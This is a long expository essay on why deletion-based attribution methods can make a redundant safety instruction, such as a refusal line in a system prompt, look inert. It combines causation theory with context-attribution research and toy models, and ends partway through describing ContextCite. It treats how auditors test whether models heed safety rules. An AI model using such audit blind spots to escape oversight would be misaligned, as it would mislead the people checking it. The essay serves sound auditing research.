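# Why Redundant Inputs Look Causally Inert to Attribution Methods

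## What does it mean for an input to have no effect?

Researchers often want to know which parts of a prompt a large language model's output depends on. They usually remove or alter one part and measure how much the output changes. This works well when nothing else pushes the output in the same direction, but if the model would have produced the same output anyway, the part scores close to zero whether or not the model uses it. The problem is most serious when the part is a safety instruction and someone has to decide whether the model heeds it.

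Suppose a company runs a chat model with the line "refuse requests of type X" at the top of every conversation, and the model refuses 99.97% of such requests. An auditor deletes the line and resends the same requests, and the model still refuses 98.2% of them. (These invented figures follow from a simple logistic formula in which the line and the model's training push toward refusal with equal force.) With two hundred requests in each condition, the auditor would expect about 200 refusals with the line and 196 without it. That difference is not statistically significant by the usual tests, so the auditor concludes that the line does nothing.

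Whether that follows depends on why the model refuses when the line is gone, and stating the problem exactly takes a few terms.

### Prompts, weights and default behaviour

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *ContextCite*, a method for tracing a response back to the text that led to it, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) write the probability of token i given all the tokens before it as p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁). Multiplying these probabilities for every token in a response gives the probability of the whole response given the prompt. A refusal therefore has a probability, which can rise or fall while refusal remains by far the most likely response. If the model samples its answers, the auditor's 98.2% estimates the average probability of refusal over the test requests.

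The prompt usually has several parts, with different authors. The system prompt comes first. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) defines it as a block of instructions ahead of the user's input that sets the model's persona, safety constraints, output format or area of expertise. Anthropic's *System Prompts* page, where the company publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, says they also supply the current date and encourage habits such as putting code in Markdown. Real system prompts contain refusal rules as well. One that Anthropic has published instructs Claude, once it has refused a request for child safety reasons, to approach all later requests in the same conversation with extreme caution. The user prompt, which the person types, comes after the system prompt. Many systems also insert retrieved context, meaning documents or search results that software fetches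 for the model.

Everything else that shapes the output is in the weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. The weights hold facts, such as the capital of France, and dispositions, such as a tendency to refuse requests for help with violence. Both count as in-weight knowledge. Usama and Chang note that developers typically train refusal into a model after the main phase of training, using either human ratings of its responses or worked examples of good ones. The difference between prompt and weights matters for an audit because anyone with access to the prompt can delete a sentence from it, while removing a disposition from the weights requires retraining the model or editing its internals. An outside auditor can rarely do either, and both may disturb other behaviour.

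A model's default behaviour is what it does on a request when the input in question is absent. It depends on both the weights and the rest of the prompt. In the auditor's case, the model refuses 98.2% of the time by default. Developers use "default" slightly more narrowly, for the behaviour they intend when nobody has asked for anything else. For example, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of the company's rules for its models, describes a default conversational style that is "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and explains how to adapt it. In the wider sense, one set of weights can have many defaults, because the rest of the prompt can vary. Anthropic states that the prompt updates for its apps do not apply to its API, the interface through which other developers build on Claude, so a developer who tests an instruction there tests it with a different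 surrounding prompt from the one an app user gets.

Attribution means tracing an output back to the inputs or internal components that produced it. An attribution method gives each input or component an attribution score that measures how much it contributed. Ablation means removing or replacing an input or component to see what changes. The auditor ablated a single line, whereas the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues ablates many random combinations of sentences and computes its scores from the resulting changes in the response's probability.

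### Three explanations of a null result

A null result is a measured effect of zero, or one too small to distinguish from zero. The auditor's "does nothing" could describe any of three situations.

The input may be redundant, meaning that the weights or another part of the prompt already supply its content, so the output would be the same without it. "Reply in English" is redundant for a model that answers English questions in English anyway.

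The model may ignore the input, meaning that it would not follow the input even when its default behaviour differs from what the input specifies. For example, a model ignores an instruction to write exactly fifty words if it still writes three hundred.

An input may also have no effect because it is irrelevant to the requests tested. For example, the instruction "Give all prices in euros" doesn't apply to questions about medieval poetry.

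An ablation can give the same near-zero result whether an input is ignored, redundant or irrelevant, but these cases call for different responses. If the model's default behavior goes wrong, a safety line that the model ignores offers no protection, while a redundant one might. An irrelevant line has not yet been tested. The auditor can rule out irrelevance because every request was of type X. Telling whether the line was redundant or ignored requires a situation where the model would comply by default, which the auditor did not create.

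The explanations are hard to separate in published work too. Usama and Chang ran 17 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 100 queries under 20 different system prompts, and compared each model's activations with those it had under no system prompt. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment, which equals 1 when the two sets of activations have the same geometry, and defined "penetration" as the share of a model's layers where this index falls below 0.95. Across the 14 smaller models, average penetration was 50.3% for prompts that assigned a persona and 7.3% for safety prompts. The safety figure was not significantly different from the 4.9% for near-empty prompts such as "You are an AI." Yet a simple classifier could identify the category of prompt from the activations, with a mean accuracy of 97.8% and at least 85% at every layer. Usama and Chang conclude that the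 models have "seen" the safety instructions but not deeply "acted upon" them.

Much of the low number could reflect safety prompts that were irrelevant to the queries, rather than models ignoring safety instructions. The 100 queries were general ones, covering factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and instruction following. One of the safety prompts told the model to refuse requests related to violence, hacking or illegal activities, which gives even a perfectly obedient model no reason to answer a harmless factual question differently. Another result fits this reading. The prompt "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." affected the layers in almost the same pattern as the restrictive prompts, with a mean correlation of 0.997. Usama and Chang infer that restriction and permission engage the same computational pathways, but opposite instructions should also look alike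 on requests to which neither applies.

Redundancy is also a possible explanation, since Usama and Chang describe such a prompt as restating a refusal objective that training has already put in place. Their experiment can't show which of the three explanations is right. It measured representations, not refusal rates, and its causal check, which swapped activations at selected layers, used ten coding queries. The persona results hint at what penetration correlates with. A prompt asking for a Shakespearean actor reached 61.2% of layers, while one asking for a kindergarten teacher reached 36.2%. Usama and Chang attribute this difference to how far each requested style is from the model's default. If that is right, an instruction that asks for roughly what the model does anyway will score low however faithfully the model follows it.

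A null result also depends on which outcome the tester measures. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) studied context files, documents that software developers keep next to their code to instruct AI coding agents. On 138 tasks from 12 code repositories, files written by the developers improved the agents' success rate by 2.4% on average, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). But the files did change the agents' behavior. In the logs, agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when no file did.

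*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a similar split on three Python repositories. It detected no gain in correctness, though it could exclude only gains above roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the context did reduce the number of wasted runs of the full test suite. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest redundancy as one possible reason that success barely changed in their own study: Python is so common in training data that the models may already know much of what the files contain.

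### Two kinds of redundancy

Redundant content has a second carrier, and what an auditor can learn depends on where that carrier is.

An input may appear to have no effect because the same information is elsewhere in the prompt. Suppose "refuse requests of type X" appears at the top of the system prompt and again forty lines down. Deleting either copy alone hardly changes the model's behaviour, because the other remains. Deleting both shows what the instruction was contributing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the same effect with documents. When many sources contain the same information, the response changes only if all of them are removed. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with two rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment.

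The second carrier may instead be the model's weights, in which case the auditor can delete only the copy in the prompt. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give an example from the documentation of pandas, a Python library for handling data. A passage in the prompt correctly states that df.append() works in version 1.x, and the model answers accordingly. The passage may still get a low attribution score because the model may have learned the same fact in training and, as they point out, would still have it after the passage was removed.

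With two carriers there are four conditions to compare. The table sets them out for the refusal line.

| Line in the prompt | Second carrier | Where the second carrier is another line | Where the second carrier is the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Auditor can test this | Auditor can test this (99.97% refused) |
| Deleted | Present | Auditor can test this | Auditor can test this (98.2% refused) |
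| Present | Deleted | Auditor can test this | Needs a model without the training |
| Deleted | Deleted | Auditor can test this | Needs a model without the training |

The bottom two rows would show what the line can do on its own, but when the line is redundant with the weights, an auditor who has only the finished model can't fill in either row. Redundancy within the prompt is easier to test, but the auditor still has to know where the copies are. Even a ten-sentence prompt has 1,024 subsets of sentences that could be deleted, and a copy in different words is easy to miss. A rule can also be carried by both the weights and other copies in the prompt, so that even deleting every copy in the prompt changes little.

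Researchers can approximate the missing rows. Trinh and colleagues compare one model before and after extra training on the relevant material. A looser approach compares subjects that a model knows to different degrees. In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) gave a model written profiles of 14 people who had left autobiographies and asked it to predict how each would respond to situations from parts of the book left out of the profile. The profile helped more where the model knew less about the person from training, as we would expect if overlap with information in the weights makes a profile less useful. This is suggestive at best, since the people also differ in other ways and the profiles come from Gulaya's own software.

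A passage can be accurate and relevant and still get a low score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that caused a model to produce a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support the statement. The pandas passage fully supports the answer but may not have caused any of it. Trinh and colleagues similarly distinguish the text of a passage from the knowledge it carries. Deleting the passage tests whether the text made a difference, but the knowledge may still have been essential to the answer and come from the model's weights.

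The auditor's case raises two questions. The first is how attribution and ablation methods behave when an input is redundant, and whether the more elaborate methods do any better than deleting a line and counting refusals. The second is what an auditor can infer about whether the model follows a safety instruction when deleting that instruction changes almost nothing.

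## When two causes are each enough, is either one a cause?

Deleting a line and counting refusals is a version of the but-for test, the rule that C caused E only if E would not have happened without C. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases and traces the idea to David Hume in 1748. Philosophers usually start from Lewis's (1973) analysis in *Causation*, in which an event e depends causally on a separate event c if both happened and e would not have happened without c. Lewis counts c as a cause of e whenever a chain of such dependences runs from c to e.

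Tracing a chain of dependence identifies some causes that the simple counterfactual test misses. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a window, and Billy, who was about to throw his own, gives up and puts it down. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy would have, so the window would have broken anyway. But the rock being in mid-flight depends on Suzy's throw, and the window breaking depends on the rock being in mid-flight, because Billy has given up by then.

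Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks that hit a window at the same time, each hard enough to break it. Without Suzy's throw, or without her rock at any point on its path, Billy's rock would still break the window, and vice versa. No chain of dependence runs from either throw to the breaking, so neither throw counts as a cause.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Both stories are cases of redundant causation. Schaffer (2003), following Lewis, uses this term in *Overdetermining Causes* for cases where several events happen and each would have caused the effect without the others. In preemption only one of the events actually causes the effect, whereas in overdetermination they are on a par, so neither rock arrives first or knocks the other off course.

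Bernstein distinguishes early from late preemption in *What Causally Insensitive Events Tell us About Overdetermination*. In early preemption, the cause stops the backup process before it finishes, as when Billy loses heart and doesn't throw. In late preemption, both throw, and Suzy's faster rock breaks the window before Billy's arrives. Lewis's chains don't help with the late form, because Billy's rock is already in the air and would break the window if Suzy's vanished. *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System* (Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2025) points out that some writers call preemption late when the effect cuts the backup off, while others use the term when nothing interrupts the backup but it still doesn't finish.

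A refusal line and a trained disposition to refuse could be related in any of these ways. Both might push toward refusal at once, like rocks that land together. Or the line might produce the refusal while the disposition has no effect unless the line is removed. Some components in neural networks act as backups in this way. In either case, an auditor who deletes the line sees the same refusals.

### Each cause, or only the pair?

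Most people think Suzy's rock caused the window to break if it arrived first. They disagree about the case where both rocks arrive together. Schaffer calls the two main positions individualism (each throw is a cause) and collectivism (only the two throws together are a cause). A simple counterfactual analysis leads to collectivism, since the window would have survived only if neither rock had been thrown. An analysis based on laws of nature leads to individualism, since either throw, together with the laws, guarantees a broken window.

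Schaffer defends individualism with four arguments. First, each throw plays the role we expect of a cause. Knowing about one rock is enough to predict and explain the breaking, throwing that rock harder would have broken the window more violently, and a judge would not excuse either vandal because of the other. Second, an unbroken physical process leads from each throw into the glass. Third, he asks collectivists what each rock does individually. If it does nothing, the pair's power to break the window is unexplained. If it contributes a share of the force, that share was enough to break the window, and it is hard to see why it shouldn't count. Fourth, he thinks collectivist intuitions come from how we describe a case. We think of nine riflemen as nine causes and of one firing squad as one, though the shots are the same.

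The philosopher D. H. Mellor argued for collectivism on the ground that causes must raise the probability of their effects. Once Billy's rock is on its way, the probability that the window breaks is already 1, so Suzy's rock cannot raise it. A leave-one-out score rests on similar reasoning, since it measures how far an input raises the log-probability of an output when everything else stays in place. Schaffer replies that preemption already refutes the requirement that causes raise probabilities. If a vandal with a weak arm throws a rock, and this stops a much stronger vandal from throwing, the weak throw lowers the chance that the window breaks. Yet if the weak throw does break the window, it is plainly the cause.

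I find this reply convincing against the claim that causes must always raise the probability of their effects, but it doesn't settle what to say about two rocks that land together. Schaffer concedes that his argument from complete processes is programmatic, because it relies on the hope that tracing processes is the right way to treat preemption.

Swanson's *Indeterminacy in Causation* takes a third position, that it is indeterminate whether Suzy's throw caused the window to break, and likewise for Billy's, but determinate that the break was caused by the fact that one or the other threw. Swanson objects to individualism on practical grounds. If a thicker window breaks only when two rocks hit it, stopping one rock saves it, but stopping one rock does not save the ordinary window. Calling each throw simply "a cause" in both cases leaves out this difference, which anyone protecting windows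 would want to know. An auditor needs to know both whether the line helps produce the model's refusal and whether the model would still refuse without it. The but-for test establishes only the second.

### When an extra cause leaves no mark

Some philosophers deny that overdetermination ever happens. Martin Bunzl argued in 1979 that two rocks break a window differently from one, with more force and a different pattern of shards. He concluded that the actual breaking needed both rocks, which makes them joint causes, like a match and the oxygen it burns in. Schaffer answers that defining effects this strictly counts far too many things as causes. A dog barking in the distance slightly changes how a murder happens, but it doesn't cause the murder. Likewise, if every tiny shift in the output probabilities counted as a different effect, almost any word in the prompt would be a cause of every refusal.

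Bernstein answers Bunzl with a different sort of effect. If the window is connected to an alarm that sounds whenever the glass breaks, two rocks hitting at once produce the same sound as one would. Bernstein calls such an effect physically insensitive to a class of causes, meaning that changing which of them occur makes no significant physical difference to it. If the alarm instead grows louder with the force of the blow, the two throws jointly cause the loud sound. Whether a case is overdetermination or joint causation can thus depend on the effect, even when everything leading up to it is the same. Insensitivity also has limits. A missile would affect an alarm that a second rock doesn't, and some effects stay constant only within a certain range of force.

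Bernstein admits that the boundary between significant and insignificant differences is arbitrary, and suggests treating sensitivity as a matter of degree. This fits the auditor's example well. A refusal recorded as yes or no is like the plain alarm. The probability of refusal is more like the alarm with a volume control, since it was slightly higher when the line was present. The same line can look like a redundant cause of the refusal and a contributing cause of its probability.

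### Two fires and the NESS test

Courts also have to decide such cases. In *Kingston v. Chicago & N. W. Ry. Co* (Owen, 1927), a Wisconsin case, sparks from a railway's locomotive started one fire, and a second fire of unknown origin came from another direction. The fires merged 940 feet north of the plaintiff's property and destroyed it. The jury found that each fire was a proximate cause, meaning a cause direct enough to support liability, and the court upheld both findings. Under a strict but-for test, the railway could have escaped liability by arguing that the other fire would have destroyed the property anyway.

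The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a replacement in 1985, building on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart, Tony Honoré and J. L. Mackie. Under his NESS test, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. In Halpern's version, A is a cause of B if some set of actual events that includes A is sufficient for B but stops being sufficient when A is removed. In the case of the two fires, the set can contain just the railway's fire, which was enough to destroy the property. Removing that fire leaves an empty set, which is not sufficient, so the fire is a cause. The other fire is a cause for the same reason. Wright (2021) reports in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* that academics now generally accept the analysis, as do a growing number of courts that know of it.

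Halpern's main objection is that Wright never defines "sufficient". Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison acts. The poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for death, but the drinking alone does not, so the poisoning seems to pass the test. Wright replies that the sufficient set must also include the condition that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern answers that the set is sufficient without this condition, because once Pamela has drunk the tea, she either lives until the poison kills her or is already dead by then.

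In a second example, whether a factory counts as a cause depends on which alternatives one allows. One factory discharges 15 units of effluent and another 13, and 14 units are enough to cause injury. If the first factory could only discharge 15 units or none, the second factory's 13 units never make a difference. If the first could also have discharged 4 units, those 13 units can make a difference, and the second factory counts as a cause. Likewise, whether a weak instruction counts as a cause alongside a strong default depends on whether the default could have been weaker without disappearing.

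### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl made these ideas precise with structural equations, which state how the value of each variable depends on others. Let I = 1 mean that the refusal line is in the prompt, P = 1 that the model's default is to refuse, and R = 1 that it refuses. If either is enough, the equation is

R = I OR P,

and in the auditor's case all three variables equal 1. This ignores the small percentages, but it captures the structure. The but-for test sets I to 0 and leaves P alone. Then R = 0 OR 1 = 1, the refusal remains, and I fails.

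Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition repairs the test by allowing a contingency, a hypothetical setting of other variables. For I = 1 to be a cause of R = 1, three conditions must hold:

- Both I = 1 and R = 1 actually occurred.
- Under some contingency, changing I changes R, while keeping I = 1 keeps R = 1, even if some of the altered variables go back to their actual values.
- The proposed cause contains nothing superfluous.

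Under the contingency P = 0, setting I = 0 gives R = 0 OR 0 = 0, so the refusal disappears. Setting I = 1 gives R = 1 OR 0 = 1, and R remains 1 when P is restored to 1. The line is therefore a cause of the refusal, and by symmetry so is the default.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, allows only contingencies that hold other variables at their actual values. P must then stay at 1, so R stays at 1 whatever happens to I, and the line on its own is no longer a cause. Setting both I and P to 0 does give R = 0. Since neither change is enough alone, the smallest cause is the conjunction "I = 1 and P = 1", and the line is part of a cause. Halpern remarks that what we call causes in ordinary speech often correspond to parts of causes in this sense.

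The verdicts are easier to judge alongside two other equations. In the first, the model refuses only if the line and the default both favour refusal. In the second, the default alone determines whether the model refuses, and the line has no effect.

| Test | Redundant line: R = I OR P | Line needed: R = I AND P | Ignored line: R = P |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Not a cause | Cause | Not a cause |
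| NESS | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2005 | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Halpern, 2015 | Part of a cause | Cause | Neither a cause nor part of one |

Only the but-for test fails to distinguish a redundant line from an ignored one. The other three can distinguish them because they depend on what the line would do if the default did not favour refusal, which deleting the line can't show.

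Even so, not everyone will accept that a redundant line is a cause. Halpern discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, but the assassin has had a change of heart and never added the poison, and the victim survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival. Yet the victim survives if there is an antidote or no poison, which has the same form as R = I OR P, so the 2005 definition makes the antidote a cause and the 2015 definition makes it part of one.

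Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock developed one response, which excludes contingencies less normal than what actually happened. Poisoned coffee is abnormal, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause. For a safety line, these may be the wrong contingencies to exclude, because people write such lines partly for the abnormal occasions when the default fails, much as a bodyguard carries an antidote.

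The choice of variables also matters. In late preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw, but only Suzy's rock hits the window. The equation "the window breaks if Suzy or Billy throws" treats the two throws alike. Halpern distinguishes them by adding variables for whose rock hits. If we remove Suzy's throw while holding fixed that Billy's rock doesn't hit, the window doesn't break. Suzy's throw is therefore a cause even under the stricter definition, and Billy's is not.

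Adding detail to a model can also turn part of a cause into a full cause. Suppose we add three variables to the refusal example, recording whether the refusal came about through the line only, the default only, or both. In fact it came about through both. If we hold the first two variables at "no" and delete the line, no route to refusal is left, so the line becomes a cause. Halpern considers this a virtue, since someone who includes such variables presumably cares how the effect came about. But two auditors can then agree on every refusal and disagree about whether the line caused it, because one of them has a more detailed model.

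### How much responsibility?

A yes-or-no definition of causation can't distinguish a redundant cause from an indispensable one. Chockler and Halpern therefore introduced a degree of responsibility in *Responsibility and Blame*. It is 0 for anything that is not a cause and 1/(1+k) for a cause, where k is the smallest number of changes to other variables needed to make the effect depend on that cause.

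Their example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so k = 0 and each of those voters has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so k = 5 and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In R = I OR P, setting P to 0 is enough to make the refusal depend on the line, so k = 1 and the line's degree of responsibility is 1/(1+1) = 1/2. The default also gets 1/2. If the prompt contained a second copy of the line, both copies and the default would each get 1/3. In the AND case, the line and the default each get 1.

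Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, so a degree of 1/2 does not mean half of the credit. The degrees of the eleven voters in the 11–0 election add up to 11/6. The degree also doesn't measure a cause's strength. Halpern describes a voter with a small block of votes next to one with a large block who may split it. The small voter gets 1/2, even with a single vote against a thousand. Halpern calls the definition naive and mentions alternatives, such as 1/2 to the power k or weights for the variables. A paper on human judgment suggests that people also consider how many ways there are to make an event decisive.

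Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame allows for uncertainty about the causal structure by taking the expected degree of responsibility over the situations someone considers possible. Suppose an auditor gives probability q to the line being redundant and 1 − q to its being ignored. The line's degree of responsibility is 1/2 if it is redundant and 0 if it is ignored, so its degree of blame for the refusal is q/2. In this simplified model, deleting the line doesn't change q, because the refusal remains in both cases.

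### Two officers, one order

In 2000 Schaffer described trumping, a kind of redundancy that he distinguished from both overdetermination and ordinary preemption. A major and a sergeant both shout "Charge!" at the same moment, and a corporal charges. Soldiers obey the higher rank when orders compete, so Schaffer holds that the major's order causes the charge, even though the sergeant's reaches the corporal just as fully.

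Removing orders won't reveal this, because if either the sergeant or the major is silent, the corporal charges on the other's order. If each variable records only whether an officer shouted "Charge!", the equation is again a plain OR, and the two officers are interchangeable.

The difference appears when the officers give different orders. If the major shouts "Retreat!" and the sergeant "Charge!", the corporal retreats. If they swap orders, the corporal charges. If each officer's variable can take three values, "charge", "retreat" and silence, then even when both give the same order, the major's passes the but-for test, because a different order from the major would have produced a different action. The sergeant's order still fails. Deletion tests only what would have happened if the major had said nothing, not what would have happened if the major had said the opposite. A system prompt and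 a user's message that ask for the same thing could be related like these two orders, with the model following one while its output merely happens to match the other.

Lewis's later theory, on which causes influence whether, when and how their effects occur, handles the case in roughly this way. Bernstein objects that trumping is overdetermination with an insensitive effect. Both orders run their full course, either would have produced the same charge, and no process interrupts another. The only asymmetry is the rule about rank, and Bernstein thinks we should classify redundant causes by the processes that take place, not by such rules. A defender can answer that the rules are what make one order effective.

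Bernstein also argues that influence doesn't separate the candidates. In another of Schaffer's examples, Merlin and later Morgana each cast a spell to turn a prince into a frog, and the first spell of the day takes effect at midnight. Casting Merlin's spell a second later, or an inch to the left, would change nothing. That is true, but if his spell had been for a toad, the prince would have become one. Sarmiento and colleagues describe trumping as the least clearly defined of the standard cases, and the dispute over what to call it remains open. Both sides agree about the response to contrary orders, which matters more than the label to someone testing prompts.

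### Removing information and tracing production

Two more recent definitions depart from the Halpern–Pearl approach. In *Actual Causation*, Andreas and Günther (2022) keep the equations but remove information about what happened until what remains does not settle whether the effect occurred, rather than supposing that the cause was absent. An event is a cause only if restoring it then settles that the effect occurs, and still does so whichever other actual events are also restored.

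For R = I OR P, we have to forget P as well as I and R, because P = 1 alone guarantees a refusal. R could then be either 0 or 1. If we set I = 1, the equation gives R = 1, so the line is a cause. The same steps make the default a cause. If the true equation is R = P, setting I = 1 leaves R open, so the ignored line is not a cause. The method reaches the intuitive verdict without a contingency in which the default is different. But it needs the equation, and the auditor wanted to know whether that equation is R = I OR P or R = P.

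*Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) begins by distinguishing dependence from production. An effect depends on a cause if it would have been different without it. A cause produces an effect if its influence reaches the effect through a chain of intermediate events. Suzy's faster rock produces the breaking, although the breaking doesn't depend on it. The paper contrasts this with a switch that sends current through one of two circuits, either of which lights the same lamp. Intuitively, the switch isn't a cause of the lamp's lighting, but it is one under the Halpern–Pearl definitions.

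Lee and Bareinboim's definition has three requirements. First, the effect must depend on the cause under some contingency, which may alter only variables that stay the same when the cause changes. Second, every intermediate event on some path from cause to effect must itself be a cause. Third, the alternative to the cause must not meet the same requirements for the same effect. The redundant line meets all three if the default is independent of it. P then keeps its value when we delete the line, so the contingency can set P = 0, and under that contingency the refusal depends on the line. The second requirement holds because the path is direct and has no intermediate events. The third holds because, if we delete the line, its absence is not a cause of the refusal.

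The verdict changes if the default becomes active only when the line is missing. P then changes whenever I does, so the contingency is no longer available. The refusal occurs either way, and the line counts as a switch between two routes to it. Lee and Bareinboim show that a preempting cause looks exactly like a switch in a model that takes the backup for granted and leaves out the intermediate steps. Telling them apart requires variables that trace how the effect came about. For a language model, those variables would have to describe its internal workings, which a record of prompts and refusals doesn't include. Lee and Bareinboim tested their algorithm on random causal models with up to 20 variables, so anyone applying it to a network would first have to reduce the network to a very small diagram.

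## Why does removing a redundant input change so little?

Counting refusals ignores the probabilities behind them, which can show how much less likely a refusal becomes without the line even when the model still refuses. The usual measure is the leave-one-out score. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define it for a response R, a query Q and a context C made up of separate sources, such as sentences or paragraphs. The score of source sᵢ is

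log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ).

The model first writes R in answer to the full prompt. The researcher then adds up the natural log probabilities of R's tokens, each given the prompt and the earlier tokens of R. After deleting sᵢ from the prompt, the researcher recomputes the sum for the same R. The score is the first sum minus the second, so a score of 2 means that R is e², or about 7.4, times as likely with the source as without it.

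Scoring a prompt with 98 sentences takes 99 passes through the model, and much recent work tries to reduce this computation. Liu and colleagues approximate the scores up to 300 times faster, partly by using a smaller model from the same family. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm whose number of model evaluations doesn't grow with prompt length, provided that the output responds smoothly enough to partial deletions. Both methods still approximate the same score, so if the exact score of a redundant line is zero, a good approximation is also close to zero.

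The score is a graded version of the but-for test. Cohen-Wang and colleagues state the assumption behind it: if part of the context led to a response, "removing it should substantially affect this response." This assumption fails when the response is overdetermined. A tiny score can arise in two different ways, and different remedies work for each. Two toy models show the difference.

### When the instruction adds to the default

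The first model uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). Log-odds are 0 when p is one half and grow without limit as p approaches 1, whereas a probability stops at 1 and its logarithm stops at 0. Suppose that

log-odds of refusal = b + w·s,

where b is the strength of the default, s is 1 if the instruction is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, and w is the strength of the instruction. Let w = 4.

With b = 4, the log-odds of refusal are 8 with the instruction and 4 without it, which gives the auditor's probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.982. Removing the instruction changes the log-probability of refusal by only 0.018. With b = −2, the log-odds are 2 and −2, the probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119, and the log-probability changes by 2.0. The leave-one-out score is more than a hundred times larger in the second case, although the instruction adds 4 to the log-odds both times.

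The instruction looks inert at b = 4 because the output is saturated, meaning it is already so close to its limit that further support barely changes it. Without the instruction, the log-probability of refusal is −0.018, and it cannot rise above 0, so even an infinitely strong instruction would score at most 0.018. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues count the relevant sources in a context, they include a source only if excluding it changes the response's probability by a factor of at least two. A source that supports a response cannot meet this threshold if the response's probability is still above one half without it.

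The score is small, but the practical effect is large. Across a million requests of type X, the instruction would cut the number the model fails to refuse from about 18,000 to about 335, a 54-fold reduction. Scoring the rare outcome shows this effect, because the log-probability of *not* refusing changes by 3.98. Adding the 0.018 change in the log-probability of refusing gives the log-odds change of 4.

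An auditor who can only count responses will find log-odds hard to estimate. With the instruction in place, the model fails about once in 3,000 requests, so a sample of 200 will usually contain no failures, making the estimated log-odds infinite. Detecting that the instruction has some effect takes far fewer requests. With 600 requests in each condition, the auditor would expect about 11 failures without the instruction and none with it, which is a clear difference. Testing requests on which the default is weaker also helps, because the same instruction can then change the failure rate more.

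### When either is enough

In the second model, the log-odds of refusal are +4 if the default or the instruction supports refusal, and −4 if neither does. This is the equation R = I OR P with some randomness added. If the default supports refusal, the model refuses with probability 0.982 whether or not the instruction is there. Deleting the instruction then has no effect on the probability, log-probability or log-odds of refusal, so testing more requests would not reveal one.

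In this model, adding the instruction where the default doesn't support refusal raises the log-odds of refusal from −4 to +4. The probability rises from 0.018 to 0.982, giving a leave-one-out score of 4.0. An auditor can see this effect only by removing the other carrier or finding requests where it is absent. With 200 requests, the additive model predicts about 196 refusals without the instruction and 200 with it, while the either-is-enough model predicts 196 in both cases, so the auditor's small experiment can barely distinguish the two models.

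If another part of the prompt carries the same information, the remedy is to delete both. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, tried this on long documents that state the same fact more than once. In one report, for example, a chart and a sentence on page 7 both give the share of voters who saw "more mudslinging than in past elections", and so do a chart and a sentence on page 34. The researchers first covered only the passage that a benchmark listed as the evidence, then every passage they had found that stated the fact. Across four models, 76–94% of correct answers stayed correct when only the listed evidence was covered, but only 20–53% did when every known copy was covered. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correctly answered questions per model, and some answers stayed correct because the value was still visible in a figure or logo. Even so, the gap is far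 larger than the effect of covering random lines of the same total area.

Finding the copies is the hard part. Yuan and colleagues built an automatic detector that found about 55% of the pages with copies, and 68% of the pages it flagged had one. Covering what it found still closed 78% of the gap between covering only the listed evidence and covering every known copy. A cruder rule covered every block of text containing a key phrase or number. It removed the answers at least as well but blanked out three times the area.

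Some shortcuts make the problem worse. One of Liu and colleagues' methods scores whole paragraphs first, discards those with low scores, and examines sentences only in the rest. It assumes that a paragraph's score is roughly the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the correlation between the two was 0.97. But this assumption fails in the either-is-enough model with no support from the default, where two copies of an instruction in one paragraph each score 0 while the paragraph scores 4.0. If the copies are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs score 0, and the method could discard both.

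A score of zero can also lead to a wrong conclusion about where the model's knowledge came from. Trinh and colleagues adapt leave-one-out to separate knowledge in the prompt from knowledge in the weights. If no segment has a positive score, they label every segment as covered by the weights. Two identical passages would get this label even if the model had learned nothing about their subject in training.

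The response itself can also carry the redundant information. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model writing "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The context mentions the year of birth, but the second sentence may not be attributed to it, because the first sentence already supplies the year and stays in place when that mention is removed. An auditor who scores only the explanation that follows "I can't help with that" could miss an instruction's effect for the same reason.

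### Fitting a model to many deletions

ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, deletes many sources at once. It takes a response R and a context with d sources and proceeds as follows:

1. It draws a random subset of the sources, keeping each with probability one half.
2. It computes the probability of R when the prompt contains only that subset, and converts it to log-odds.
3. After repeating this, typically 32 to 256 times, it fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sources were present.
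4. It returns the weight of each source in the linear model as that source's score.

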